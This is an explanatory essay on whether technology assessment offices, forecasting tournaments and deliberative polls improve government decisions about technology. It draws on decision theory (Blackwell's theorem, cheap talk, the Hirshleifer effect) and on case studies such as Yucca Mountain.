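# Does Better Information Improve Institutional Decisions About Technology?

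## What counts as better information and as a better decision

Governments constantly make decisions about technology, such as whether to fund a reactor design, license a gene therapy or restrict the export of a computer chip. The legislators and officials responsible are seldom specialists in the technology, and since the early 1970s several institutions have tried to help them by supplying better information. Technology assessment offices write studies for parliaments, forecasting tournaments produce probabilities of future events, and deliberative polls record what ordinary citizens think after learning about an issue. People disagree about whether this information leads to better decisions, partly because "better" can mean different things. An accurate forecast, a report that members of parliament read, a vote that changes because of the report and a policy that turns out well are four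 different achievements, and each needs separate evidence.

### The three institutions

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options. The US Congress set up the first office for it, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. One motive, according to Grunwald (2026) in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, was that the president and the departments had far more money, staff and scientific knowledge than Congress. European parliaments began to follow in the 1980s. Grunwald heads the German office, which works for the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Its members choose the topics by consensus, so that the majority cannot suppress the minority's questions. Outside scientists supply expert studies, and the office's staff turn these into a report. The report sets out the options with their costs, risks and likely conflicts, and leaves the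 choice to the politicians.

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for defined future events, such as a 35% chance that a certain president leaves office by June, and organisers score them on accuracy. The forecasts are meant for analysts and the officials they brief. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded the best-known tournaments, which ran from 2011 to 2015. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock and Mellers's own programme, the Good Judgment Project, won.

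A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they study an issue together. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers first poll the sample, then send the participants balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts and politicians, and answer the original survey again. Samples typically range from about 200 people to more than 400, and organisers have held over 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The result, which goes to both governments and the public, is an estimate of what the population would think if it had time to learn about the issue. In a 2011 South Korean poll, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless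 of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

### What accuracy means

Forecasts have the clearest test. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

- 90% on an event that happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 90% on an event that does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

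A forecaster with one of each averages 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. (Some researchers add the squared gap for the event's not happening as well, which doubles all these figures.)

Calibration is a narrower property. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone may not make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but listeners still don't know which days to take an umbrella.

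Neither measure works without numbers. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, so a forecaster who uses the phrase can never be proved wrong. Vague wording may also lead to bad decisions. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes how Gray, an American officer who helped appraise the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, believed that their own imprecise wording had contributed to the blunder.

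Accuracy is less clearly defined for the other two institutions. Much of a technology assessment consists of conditional claims, such as what will happen if parliament subsidises a technology. If parliament doesn't subsidise it, nobody finds out whether the claim was right. A deliberative poll doesn't predict an event, so the 78% can't later turn out to be true or false. Critics can still check whether the sample resembled the population, whether the briefing material was fair and whether the participants' factual knowledge improved.

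### From information to result

For information to improve a result, several steps must succeed. Someone has to produce accurate information, it has to reach the person who decides, and that person has to believe it. It then has to change the choice, and the new choice has to turn out better than the one it replaced. Researchers often measure only uptake, which means that decision-makers used the information, whether or not it changed their decision.

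Suppose a parliamentary committee must choose between subsidising hydrogen buses and battery buses. Its assessment office gives an 85% chance that battery buses will be cheaper within four years, and they are. If the report came out a week after the vote, its accuracy could not have improved the decision. Suppose instead that the report came out in time and the chair read and believed it, but the committee still voted for hydrogen because the country's only hydrogen bus factory is in the chair's district. Or suppose the report did persuade the committee to switch to batteries, but two winters later a fault in the battery packs took half the fleet off the road. The outcome was then bad even though the forecast was accurate and changed the vote.

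In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished a weather forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches the observed weather, from its value, meaning how much decision-makers benefit from using it. Value is much harder to measure, so traditional estimates assume statistically sophisticated users who understand perfectly how good the forecast is. According to *What is the true value of forecasts?*, such models don't measure the benefit to actual users. The American forecasting programme's goal also concerned the forecasts rather than their use. As stated in IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, it was to improve the accuracy, precision and timeliness of intelligence forecasts, which a programme could do without changing any official's decision.

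Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, tried to count how much research drops out at each stage between scholars and practical use. In 1998 they asked Canadian social scientists how their research from the previous five years had been used. Of the 1,229 who gave usable answers, 868 had passed results to practitioners or professionals, 800 thought the recipients had read and understood them, and 630 reported citations in the recipients' own documents. Efforts to adopt the results were reported by 534, an influence on choices and decisions by 460, and a practical application by 412. The largest drop was at the first stage, where 361 scholars had rarely or never passed anything on.

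These figures are generous, because the scholars were judging their own influence and an answer of "sometimes" was enough to count as success at each rung. The ladder also doesn't measure whether the research was correct or whether the decisions it influenced were better.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

A decision can be judged by how well things went afterwards or by its process, meaning whether the people making it looked at the real alternatives, used the information they could get and weighed the risks sensibly. The two judgments can differ because chance affects the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who calls a decision "a bet" whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds.

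Their example is a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If those who survive it live to 70 on average, a 92% chance of 15 more years averages 13.8 years, compared with 10 without surgery. With the pain relief as well, surgery is a sound choice for most people, even though some will die from it.

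Baron and Hershey gave 20 students this case and others in pairs that differed only in outcome, and asked them to rate the decision, and the thinking behind it, from −3 to 3. The students rated the physician's choice to operate 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although they had all the information the physician had. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated the effect with 692 participants. Anyone who studies governments faces the same hazard. A historian who knows that a programme failed, for example, will tend to find fault with the meetings that led to it.

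Outcomes carry some information about the quality of decisions. Baron and Hershey accept them as fair evidence when someone judging a decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and they add that people can learn the true odds from a series of similar decisions. Technology policy rarely provides such a series. A country decides once or twice in a generation whether to build a new kind of reactor, and one bad result is weak evidence of the odds.

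Two studies of foreign policy support judging decisions by their process, because they suggest that process is linked to results. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined American presidents' handling of 19 crises for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, and compared these with outside experts' ratings of how each crisis ended. Crises handled with more symptoms tended to end with more damage to US interests and more international conflict. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and found that how the group handled information and how it was structured both predicted outcomes, while stress and time pressure mattered very little.

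The link is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The samples are small, and Schafer and Crichlow coded the process from case studies. Most of the writers of those studies knew how events had turned out, which can produce outcome bias. Later evidence about the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented of the 19 crises, also cast doubt on the earlier study's sources.

Judging decisions by their outcomes also requires someone to decide which outcomes are good. Both studies used national interests and the level of conflict, but technology policy has no such agreed standard. Grunwald argues that scientific models cannot optimise choices about technology because those choices rest on ideas of the good life and a just society. For example, two legislators may agree on every consequence of a gene-editing law and still disagree about whether it was an improvement.

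### Why influence is hard to prove

If the bus committee voted for batteries, it would be hard to know whether the report caused the vote, because nobody can observe how the committee would have voted without it. The text of the law would not help. In EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, where the offices of a European network describe their own work, the European Parliament's office observes that legislation seldom quotes studies and reports. The German office calls itself one of "a multitude of voices", which in the bus case might include the finance ministry, a battery manufacturer and a newspaper campaign, all in favour of batteries.

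*Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 144 studies of how research affects health policy and found the same problems. Studies that start from a piece of research and trace its effects forward tend to overstate its importance, because they cover other influences on policy less fully. Studies that start from a policy and work backwards give a more realistic overall picture, but often cannot isolate what any one piece of research contributed. Both approaches can miss slow influence, where research changes how officials think about a problem and the officials later forget where the idea came from.

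Randomised trials come closest to supplying the missing comparison. Researchers randomly choose which officials get a briefing, then compare their beliefs or choices with those of officials who got none. A difference too large to be due to chance is the effect of the briefing. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to training or no training, and found that the trained forecasters were about 10% more accurate. But researchers cannot randomise a parliament's single vote on nuclear power, and a trial that ends with a questionnaire does not show what the same officials would do under pressure from their party.

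A before-and-after survey measures how much the same people's views changed, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the change. Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, call the deliberation a "treatment", as an experimenter would. However, the basic design has no untreated group, so outside events between the two surveys could account for some of the change. The surveys also measure changes in the participants' views, not the government's.

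Citation counts are evidence that a document's writers came across a source, but they show little else. *Does citation matter?* examined 15 years of childhood obesity policy documents from New South Wales, Australia. Over a quarter were not publicly available, only two-thirds contained references, and just under half cited research on obesity. A count of zero is therefore very weak evidence that officials didn't use research. A high count can also mislead, since officials sometimes cite research to legitimise a view they already hold.

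Interviews and questionnaires can reveal things that documents leave out, such as who read the report, whether they trusted it, and what they discussed informally. But respondents have a stake in their answers and imperfect memories. When the British parliamentary office surveyed 50 parliamentarians in 2009, over 80% had used its briefing notes more than once in the past year. This is good evidence that parliamentarians used the notes, but it doesn't show whether the notes changed how any of them voted.

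Case histories combine documents, interviews and a timeline, and they are the best way to follow one piece of information through every step. Newson and colleagues report that researchers regard them as the gold standard, though an expensive one. But researchers mostly pick cases where they expect to find influence, so case histories can show how influence happens but not how often. Nearly all of them were also done two to twenty years afterward, and researchers have rarely followed a decision while it was still open.

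## The view that better information improves decisions

The most optimistic of the three main views is that governments make poor decisions about technology largely because they know too little, and would make better ones with better information. The founders of technology assessment, forecasting tournaments and deliberative polls all held some version of this view. They disagreed about whether governments most needed to know about the technology itself, the reliability of their experts, or what the public would want if it had studied the issue. A theorem from decision theory supports all these versions, but only under conditions that governments often fail to meet.

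### Legislators without experts

In the early 1960s the US Congress was voting on a fast-growing research budget, including the Moon landing programme, and several members admitted that they could not judge what they were paying for. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, follows their complaints through to the founding of the Office of Technology Assessment. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said that its members had to take a great deal "on faith" because they were not scientists. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska said that when committees wanted an expert opinion on a programme, they too often got it from the scientists who had conceived the programme and would spend the money.

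Bartlett objected to the source of the information as much as to the amount. A witness who would praise a programme whether or not it was any good can't help a committee judge it, however learned the testimony. Charles Mosher, the senior Republican on the science subcommittee, had a different worry. He said in 1966 that most committees deal with subjects on which "the whole human race has had some experience", but that his own did not. His colleague Weston Vivian, who had an engineering background, questioned expert witnesses so much better than the other members did that Mosher called it a revelation. In the 1972 debate on the bill, Mosher told the House that Congress was too often "flying blind".

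Emilio Daddario, the subcommittee's chairman, wanted early warning as well as independent advice. He blamed technology for part of almost every major problem, especially pollution, but also thought better-managed technology was part of almost every solution. Congress accepted both arguments in the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. It told the new office to give early indications of a technology's good and bad effects, and said it needed "competent, unbiased information", which it would use as "one factor" in its decisions. In a guide to the law for members of Congress, also titled *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, Hahn and Chalk (1972) wrote that Congress should be one of the best informed institutions in the country, but that every policy decision would still rest on incomplete information.

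The House passed the bill 256 to 118, with Republicans splitting 76 to 79. H. R. Gross of Iowa called the office "one more boondoggling board". Larry Ruff, an economist, had made a more serious objection at the hearings. He argued that societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even those in the past, and proposed charging polluters a fee instead. Setting a fee takes less foresight than a full assessment, but it still requires an estimate of the damage.

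People still make the founders' argument, though the office closed in 1995. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* cites newer hearings, on 5G, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence, as evidence of Congress's ignorance.

### Experts without scores

The legislators assumed that Congress could find good experts if it hired its own. Philip Tetlock's research suggested that this would be difficult. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes a study in which some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Neither qualifications nor access to classified information distinguished the better forecasters from the worse ones. The better ones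 drew on many sources and readily said "maybe", while the worse ones applied one big idea with great confidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the media flock to confident pundits with a powerful story. A government that picks its advisers by reputation may therefore pick badly, and it won't find out unless it scores their predictions.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, applied this argument to the US intelligence agencies. Critics had blamed the agencies for failing to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency can respond to the first criticism by warning more often and to the second by warning less often, but neither makes it better at telling real threats from false ones. It can also protect itself by writing estimates too vague to be proved wrong. If agencies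 instead scored the accuracy of their analysts' probability estimates, they could learn which people, training courses and methods improved forecasts, and so catch more threats with fewer false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers noted that nobody had shown the techniques taught to all trainee analysts to work.

Scoring forecasts would also help to separate facts from values. An analyst who dreads an attack may exaggerate its probability to make politicians listen, but a rule such as the Brier score penalises this habit over many forecasts. Politicians could still decide that even a 1% chance of an attack was intolerable, but they would have to defend that position in public rather than press the analysts for a higher number.

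Gardner and Tetlock wanted the same discipline in public debate, with running tallies of forecasters' accuracy. Advocates of a policy would say in advance what they expected it to achieve and what result would make them admit they were wrong. Tetlock and colleagues expected repeated defeats to build pressure on the losing side to reconsider. This expectation is the most speculative part of the argument, since it concerns how people respond to scores rather than whether the scores are accurate. Tetlock and colleagues observe that losers can instead trivialise their mistakes.

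### Citizens without time to study

In 1939 the pollster George Gallup hoped that newspapers, radio and the new sample surveys had created "a town meeting on a national scale". Fishkin and Luskin (2005) take up that hope in their case for deliberative polling. In *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll*, Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues (2022) criticise ordinary polls for recording "top of the head" reactions to sound bites and headlines. A government that follows such a poll may give people something they would reject if they knew more. For example, someone might oppose a wind farm because they believe it will double electricity bills, then support it on learning that the increase is 2%. That person wanted affordable electricity throughout and was mistaken only about how the wind farm would affect bills.

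Other changes of mind are harder to classify. Participants may meet people whose lives are unlike their own and begin to care about something they had ignored, or they may go along with the most forceful person in the group. So it is not enough to show that opinions change, as those of electricity customers in Texas did in the 1990s. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, studies the first deliberative poll, in which 301 Britons met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. It examines how far their changes of view depended on learning facts and how far on the influence of the small groups. The more of the change that learning explains, the stronger the case for relying on the survey taken after the discussion rather than the one taken before it.

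### Blackwell's theorem

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the mathematician David Blackwell gave the general form of the idea that more information is better. He called one source of information more informative than another if a person using it could achieve every result achievable with the other, whatever the decision. Blackwell's theorem, which *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended beyond the simplest cases, makes it possible to check this by comparing the sources themselves instead of considering infinitely many decisions. The first source is more informative exactly when the second is equivalent to a noisy copy of it, made by randomly scrambling the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a third equivalent condition: everyone who updates their beliefs correctly, whatever their goals and starting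 beliefs, does at least as well on average with the first source as with the second.

Pure noise is the most scrambled copy of any source, so free information can never lower such a person's expected result. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives the intuition that a decision-maker can always ignore the information.

How much the information is worth depends on the decision:

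**Value of information = expected payoff when choosing after the signal − best expected payoff without it**

An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a regulator must approve or delay a new technology. Approval yields +10 if the technology is safe and −60 if it is harmful, delay yields 0, and the chance of harm is 20%. The expected payoff of approval is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the regulator delays and gets 0.

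Now suppose a free test gives the right answer 90% of the time for both safe and harmful technologies. The technology is safe and passes the test 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and is harmful but passes 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1). If the regulator approves whatever passes and delays the rest, the expected payoff is 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 6. Without the test it was 0, so the test is worth 6. A perfect test would be worth 8.

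A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing to the regulator. There is a 48% chance that the technology is safe and passes, and an 8% chance that it is harmful and passes. Approving only after a pass therefore has an expected value of 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 60 = 0, the same as delaying. A pass lowers the chance of harm from 20% to about 14%, the level at which approving and delaying are equally good. The regulator learns something true about the risk but never has a reason to change its choice.

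These two tests also illustrate the theorem. Anyone who had the 90% test could turn it into the 60% test by reversing three in every eight of its results at random, so nobody should prefer the 60% test, whatever their payoffs. But many pairs of sources have no ranking that holds for all payoffs. For example, a cautious test might catch every harmful technology but also fail half the safe ones, while a lenient test passes every safe technology but also half the harmful ones. The lenient test is right 90% of the time and the cautious one only 60%, but the cautious test is worth 4 to this regulator and the lenient one 2, because approving a harmful technology causes such a large loss. If that loss were only 10, the lenient test would be worth 1 and the cautious one would be worth nothing.

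### The conditions

The theorem leaves out the price of information and the time it takes to get. A test worth 6 isn't worth buying for 7, and a slow test can do more harm through delay than it prevents by reducing errors. Tetlock and Mellers think the price is rarely a problem in intelligence, where a multimillion-dollar investment might avert a multibillion-dollar fiasco. Spending $50 million, for example, would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $10 billion mistake by half a percentage point. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, who values one extra percentage point of forecasting accuracy at tens of billions of dollars, given that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. The extra accuracy is worth that much only if it reaches the decision and changes it. The regulator,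 for example, gains nothing as accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, then gains 0.2 for each further percentage point.

Correct updating means using Bayes' rule to revise a probability by as much as the evidence warrants. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that people who overreact to information can be worse off with it than without it. If the regulator's test is right only 55% of the time, a pass should lower the chance of harm from 20% to 17%, which is still too high to approve. A regulator who treats the pass as proof of safety and approves will lose 1 on average, but would have lost nothing by ignoring the test.

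Underreaction does less damage. If a regulator with the 90% test moves only a quarter of the way towards the correct probability, a pass lowers its estimate of the chance of harm to about 16%. It still delays, as it would have without the test, so it is no worse off. But Whitmeyer finds that people who underreact can do worse with a more informative source than with a less informative one, because they fail to act on some of its signals. Within a broad class of updating rules, only Bayes' rule ensures that extra information is never harmful and sometimes useful.

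Having a single decision-maker is probably the theorem's hardest condition for a government to meet. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that when several parties are involved, all of them may react to a change in what one of them knows, and the informed party can end up worse off. Information can even hurt everyone. Two towns with equal chances of a flood might agree to share the damage, but if a forecaster announces which one will flood, the other has no reason to sign. Before the announcement, both towns would have preferred the agreement to the forecast. A legislature has hundreds of members with different goals, and lobbyists and foreign governments watch what it learns. Information won't necessarily harm such a body, but the theorem no longer rules out harm.

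Deliberative polls fit the theorem least well. The regulator in the example knows how bad the harm would be and is unsure only whether it will happen, but citizens who deliberate may also change their minds about how much a harm matters. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and examines when people who are unsure of their own values should refine them before acting.

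### What the view predicts

If the view is right, decision-makers should follow advice more closely as it becomes more accurate. The regulator ignores a test that is 55% accurate and acts on one that is 90% accurate. Officials should give more weight to forecasters with better records, or to AI advisers if those prove more accurate than people. Advice should matter most when the stakes are high and the choice is close, and little when no plausible finding would change the choice.

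Results should also improve, but only on average. A regulator who follows the 90% test correctly will still approve a harmful technology in 2% of cases, so one disaster would not refute the view. But if a long series of decisions went no better with accurate advice than without it, that would be strong evidence against the view.

Some existing behaviour seems to count against the first prediction. Gardner and Tetlock complain that governments and corporations spend enormous sums on forecasts and almost nothing on checking them. During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young army statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and advised against using them. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes". Optimists can call this a bad habit that public scoring would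 cure. But Tetlock and Mellers concede a less hopeful explanation: politicians treat intelligence as a tool when they are in power and as a target when they are out of it. If so, more accurate forecasts would have little effect on their decisions.

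## The view that interests decide, whatever the information

In July 2006 the science committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on whether Congress was getting the technical analysis it needed. Its chairman, the New York Republican Sherwood Boehlert, had supported the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, but he doubted that reviving it would solve the main problem. The American Institute of Physics's account of the hearing, *Is Congress Getting the S&T Analysis It Needs?* (2006), reports his view that Congress often had sound analyses but lacked the political will to act on them.

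On this view, politicians and officials mostly know what they want, such as re-election, a bigger budget or jobs for their district, and they use whatever information helps them get it. The founding of the office partly fits this view. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* argues that Congress finally acted because of its growing clashes with the executive branch, which had misled it about the Vietnam War. If members wanted reports to use against the White House, they had less use for a report that supported it.

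On this view, even sensible, honest politicians might ignore information, disbelieve it or prefer not to have it. There are four arguments for this, and each drops a different condition that Blackwell's theorem needs.

### Information as a symbol

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March asked why organisations collect so much information that they never use. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) quotes a passage from the paper about this habit: "They ask for reports and do not read them." Organisations also often act before the information they requested arrives. This is partly because people can absorb only so much, and because the department that gathers the data is often not the one that uses it. Managers also know that critics will judge their decisions with hindsight, so they gather material on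 every outcome that critics might later blame them for missing.

Feldman and March's main explanation is that information symbolises competence. Organisations are supposed to choose rationally, and a thick file is visible evidence that they did. A minister who commissions three studies looks responsible even if nobody in the ministry reads them.

Blackwell's theorem excludes this motive because it assumes that a decision-maker's payoff depends only on what they do and what turns out to be true. Under that assumption, the regulator's 60% test was worth nothing. But if having run a test gives the regulator protection from criticism worth 1, it will pay 0.5 for the test. It would pay the same for a coin toss if the public couldn't tell the difference.

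However, an unread report is weak evidence of ritual. Organisations also collect information to watch for trouble, as a firm does with its sales figures, and they rightly leave most of it unused until something goes wrong. Better evidence would be that people produce more analysis when they disagree. The management article *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”* reports data suggesting that both uncertainty and conflict lead to more analysis, though the analysis sometimes does little to change the decision. Uncertainty is a good reason to study a problem further, but conflict is a less obvious one unless each side wants analysis that supports its own position.

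### Facts for every side

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that science gives opposing sides evidence to use against each other even when every scientist is honest and competent. A problem such as climate change or nuclear waste involves far more facts than anyone can consider together, so everyone has to be selective, and each side can choose true facts that support its position. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".

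Scientists' training may influence which facts they select. Oceanographers once planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves across long distances in the ocean, and biologists objected that the noise might harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers read the study as permission to go ahead, while the biologists thought it vindicated their opposition.

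Sarewitz's most detailed case is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. The site's safety depends partly on how fast water seeps through the rock. Field studies in the early 1980s put the rate at 4 to 10 millimetres a year, but further research lowered the estimate to between 0.1 and 1, which was low enough to meet the safety standard. That estimate lasted more than a decade, and the department had little incentive to question it. Outside pressure led it to dig a tunnel to sample the rock directly. Water 300 metres down contained isotopes from Cold War bomb tests, so it had come from the surface in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated the rate at 1 to 30 millimetres a year, and attempts to repeat the isotope analysis produced inconsistent results.

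Twenty years of research had therefore widened the uncertainty. In July 2002 President George W. Bush signed a resolution that let the department apply for a licence to build anyway. Sarewitz credits the Republican party's consolidation of power, but that is too simple, because Democrats held a narrow majority in the Senate at the time. The research was still useful, because the narrow range that everyone had trusted was probably wrong. But the better information didn't settle the dispute, and the government made its decision without waiting for a settlement.

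For comparison, Sarewitz describes a dispute that ended without science, the 2000 presidential election in Florida. The certified margin was 537 votes, and officials had left uncounted more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote or too many. An unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most of the country accepted the result. Sarewitz concludes that politicians should argue openly about values first and commission research once they have agreed on goals.

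The comparison has a weakness. A court can settle who becomes president because the law determines who has won the office, but it can't settle how fast water runs through a mountain. If the politicians guess wrong about the water, the waste will leak no matter how legitimate their procedure was.

Sarewitz's argument still shows why a legislature does not meet the theorem's condition of a single decision-maker. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes the underlying principle from a 1963 book by Richard Cyert and James March: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." New facts about Yucca Mountain might help each senator pursue their own goals without bringing the Senate closer to agreement.

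### Advisers with interests of their own

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that an adviser with a stake in the decision, like the scientists Senator Bartlett complained about, can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof without changing the theorem.

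Suppose a ministry must choose a subsidy for a new battery technology. The right amount for the ministry is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million dollars. An industry adviser knows the exact figure but always wants 10 million more. Both dislike a subsidy more the further it is from the amount they want.

If the ministry believed whatever figure it heard, the adviser would add 10 million to the truth. The ministry knows this and would subtract 10 million, so the adviser would add 20 million instead, and so on. No exact figure is believable. But a vaguer message can be:

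- "Low" means the right amount is below 30 million, so the ministry pays 15 million, the middle of that range.
- "High" means it is above 30 million, so the ministry pays 65 million.

The adviser now has no reason to lie. If the right amount is 20 million, the adviser wants 30 million, which is closer to 15 million than to 65 million, and so says "low". If the right amount is 30 million, the adviser wants 40 million, which is halfway between the two payments. If the right amount is more than 30 million, the adviser does better by saying "high".

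Without advice, the ministry would pay 50 million and miss the right amount by an average of 25 million. With the two messages, it misses by an average of 14.5 million, even though the adviser knows the right amount exactly. The adviser loses too, because the subsidy is an average of 16.5 million away from the amount it prefers, compared with 10 million if it could prove that it was telling the truth.

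The adviser can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer. If the adviser wanted only 5 million extra, three different messages would be believable. At 25 million extra or more, no message would be believable, and the ministry would gain nothing by asking.

The tests in Blackwell's theorem have fixed error rates, but an adviser's message depends on what the adviser wants the listener to do, so extra expertise may add nothing to it. The industry adviser already knows everything, and the ministry would gain more from someone less expert who shared its aims. Feldman and March described competition among many such advisers as a contest among "contending liars", in which a decision-maker would be unwise to treat any information as innocent.

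The model assumes that advisers face no penalty for what they say and that nobody can check it. Scoring advisers' forecasts, as Tetlock and Mellers propose, would weaken both assumptions, at least for claims that events soon confirm or refute. Another remedy is a neutral adviser, which Congress tried to create in 1972. At the 2006 hearing, Representative Al Green of Texas asked how a new office could avoid a "shoot the messenger" reaction when one party disliked its findings. Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey replied that it must be "scrupulously nonpartisan", but even a nonpartisan report can damage one party's case.

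### News that destroys insurance

The forecast that ruined the two towns' flood agreement is an example of the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971) demonstrated it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* with a market in claims on next year's corn, where each claim pays out under only one of two possible sets of conditions. If everyone learns the conditions before trading opens, half the claims become worthless and their owners can no longer swap them to spread their risk. Cautious traders would pay someone who knew the conditions to keep quiet until they had traded.

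Insurance works the same way. Suppose a flood will destroy exactly one of 100 houses, each worth $200,000, and nobody knows which. If every household pays $2,000 into a common fund, the fund can replace the house. Then a geologist publishes a map showing which house will flood. The other 99 households now have no reason to pay, and the one at risk can't buy cover for less than the full $200,000. The map prevents no damage and replaces a $2,000 cost for every household with a $200,000 loss for one, so all 100 would have voted to suppress it before it came out.

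The unlucky household can't protect itself by ignoring the map, as Blackwell's decision-maker could, because its neighbours have seen the map too. The theorem applies only if the decision-maker's options stay the same whatever other people learn. Political bargains often don't meet this condition. For example, 50 states might agree to bury nuclear waste wherever geologists find the best rock, but the agreement will be harder to keep once the geologists name a state.

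Hirshleifer's result has two limits. The harm disappears if people have already made their trades when the news arrives, so the households can avoid it by signing binding contracts before the map comes out. Public information also has value when people can use it to change what they build or produce. If a $50,000 wall would save the house, the map makes the 100 households $150,000 better off in total, although they may quarrel over who pays for the wall. In most decisions about technology, people can use information in this second way. The result is therefore a better explanation of why some groups resist disclosure than of why governments would ignore a sound report.

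Hirshleifer also suggests why disputes attract so much research. A horse race might cost $100 to run and produce only $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. But if several owners are each convinced that their own horse will win, and expect to make $90 by betting on it, they will gladly share the cost. Opponents in a policy dispute may likewise fund studies because each side expects the results to prove it right.

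### Interests that depend on facts

People usually want a policy because of what they think it will do, and they can be wrong about that. The committee chair who voted for hydrogen buses to protect a local factory assumed that the order would keep the factory open. If a report showed that the factory would close anyway, or could switch to battery buses, the same interest would be a reason to vote the other way.

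Sarewitz concedes in a footnote that the treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is the most obvious candidate for a controversy that science resolved. But he points out that diplomats favoured cuts before researchers had answered the main questions, and that the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes. Both points are fair, but hardly anyone had a reason to ban CFCs until research suggested that they were dangerous, and the substitutes changed what was in the industry's interest. Information therefore helped to create the interests that decided the matter.

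Many technical decisions also don't divide people along party lines. In 1832 Congress asked a panel from the Franklin Institute, a scientific society, why steamboat boilers kept exploding. The panel reported in 1836, and according to The New Atlantis, Congress followed its advice in creating what became the first federal regulatory agency. Sarewitz chose his cases because they were controversial, so they cannot show how common uncontroversial successes like this one are.

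A lack of controversy carries a risk, because fewer people check the work. In 1985 government seismologists estimated a 95% probability that a medium-sized earthquake would strike a thinly populated part of California by 1993, and expert bodies endorsed the forecast. No such earthquake had occurred by the end of 2003. Sarewitz suspects that the forecasters would have expressed less certainty if the fault had run through San Francisco.

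Holt disputed Boehlert's diagnosis more directly, telling the committee that Congress had plenty of information but lacked the ability to judge its "validity, credibility, and usefulness". If so, some of what looks like a lack of political will may be caution among people who can't tell which of several confident experts to believe.

### Convenience against accuracy

If interests decide, institutions would choose information for its political convenience, not its accuracy. Given two equally accurate forecasts, a ministry would cite the one that favours its existing plan, and a forecaster whose record improved would gain little influence. When an election brought the other party to power, the same report would lose its old supporters and gain new ones. There would be more studies on the most contested decisions, and some would arrive after the vote.

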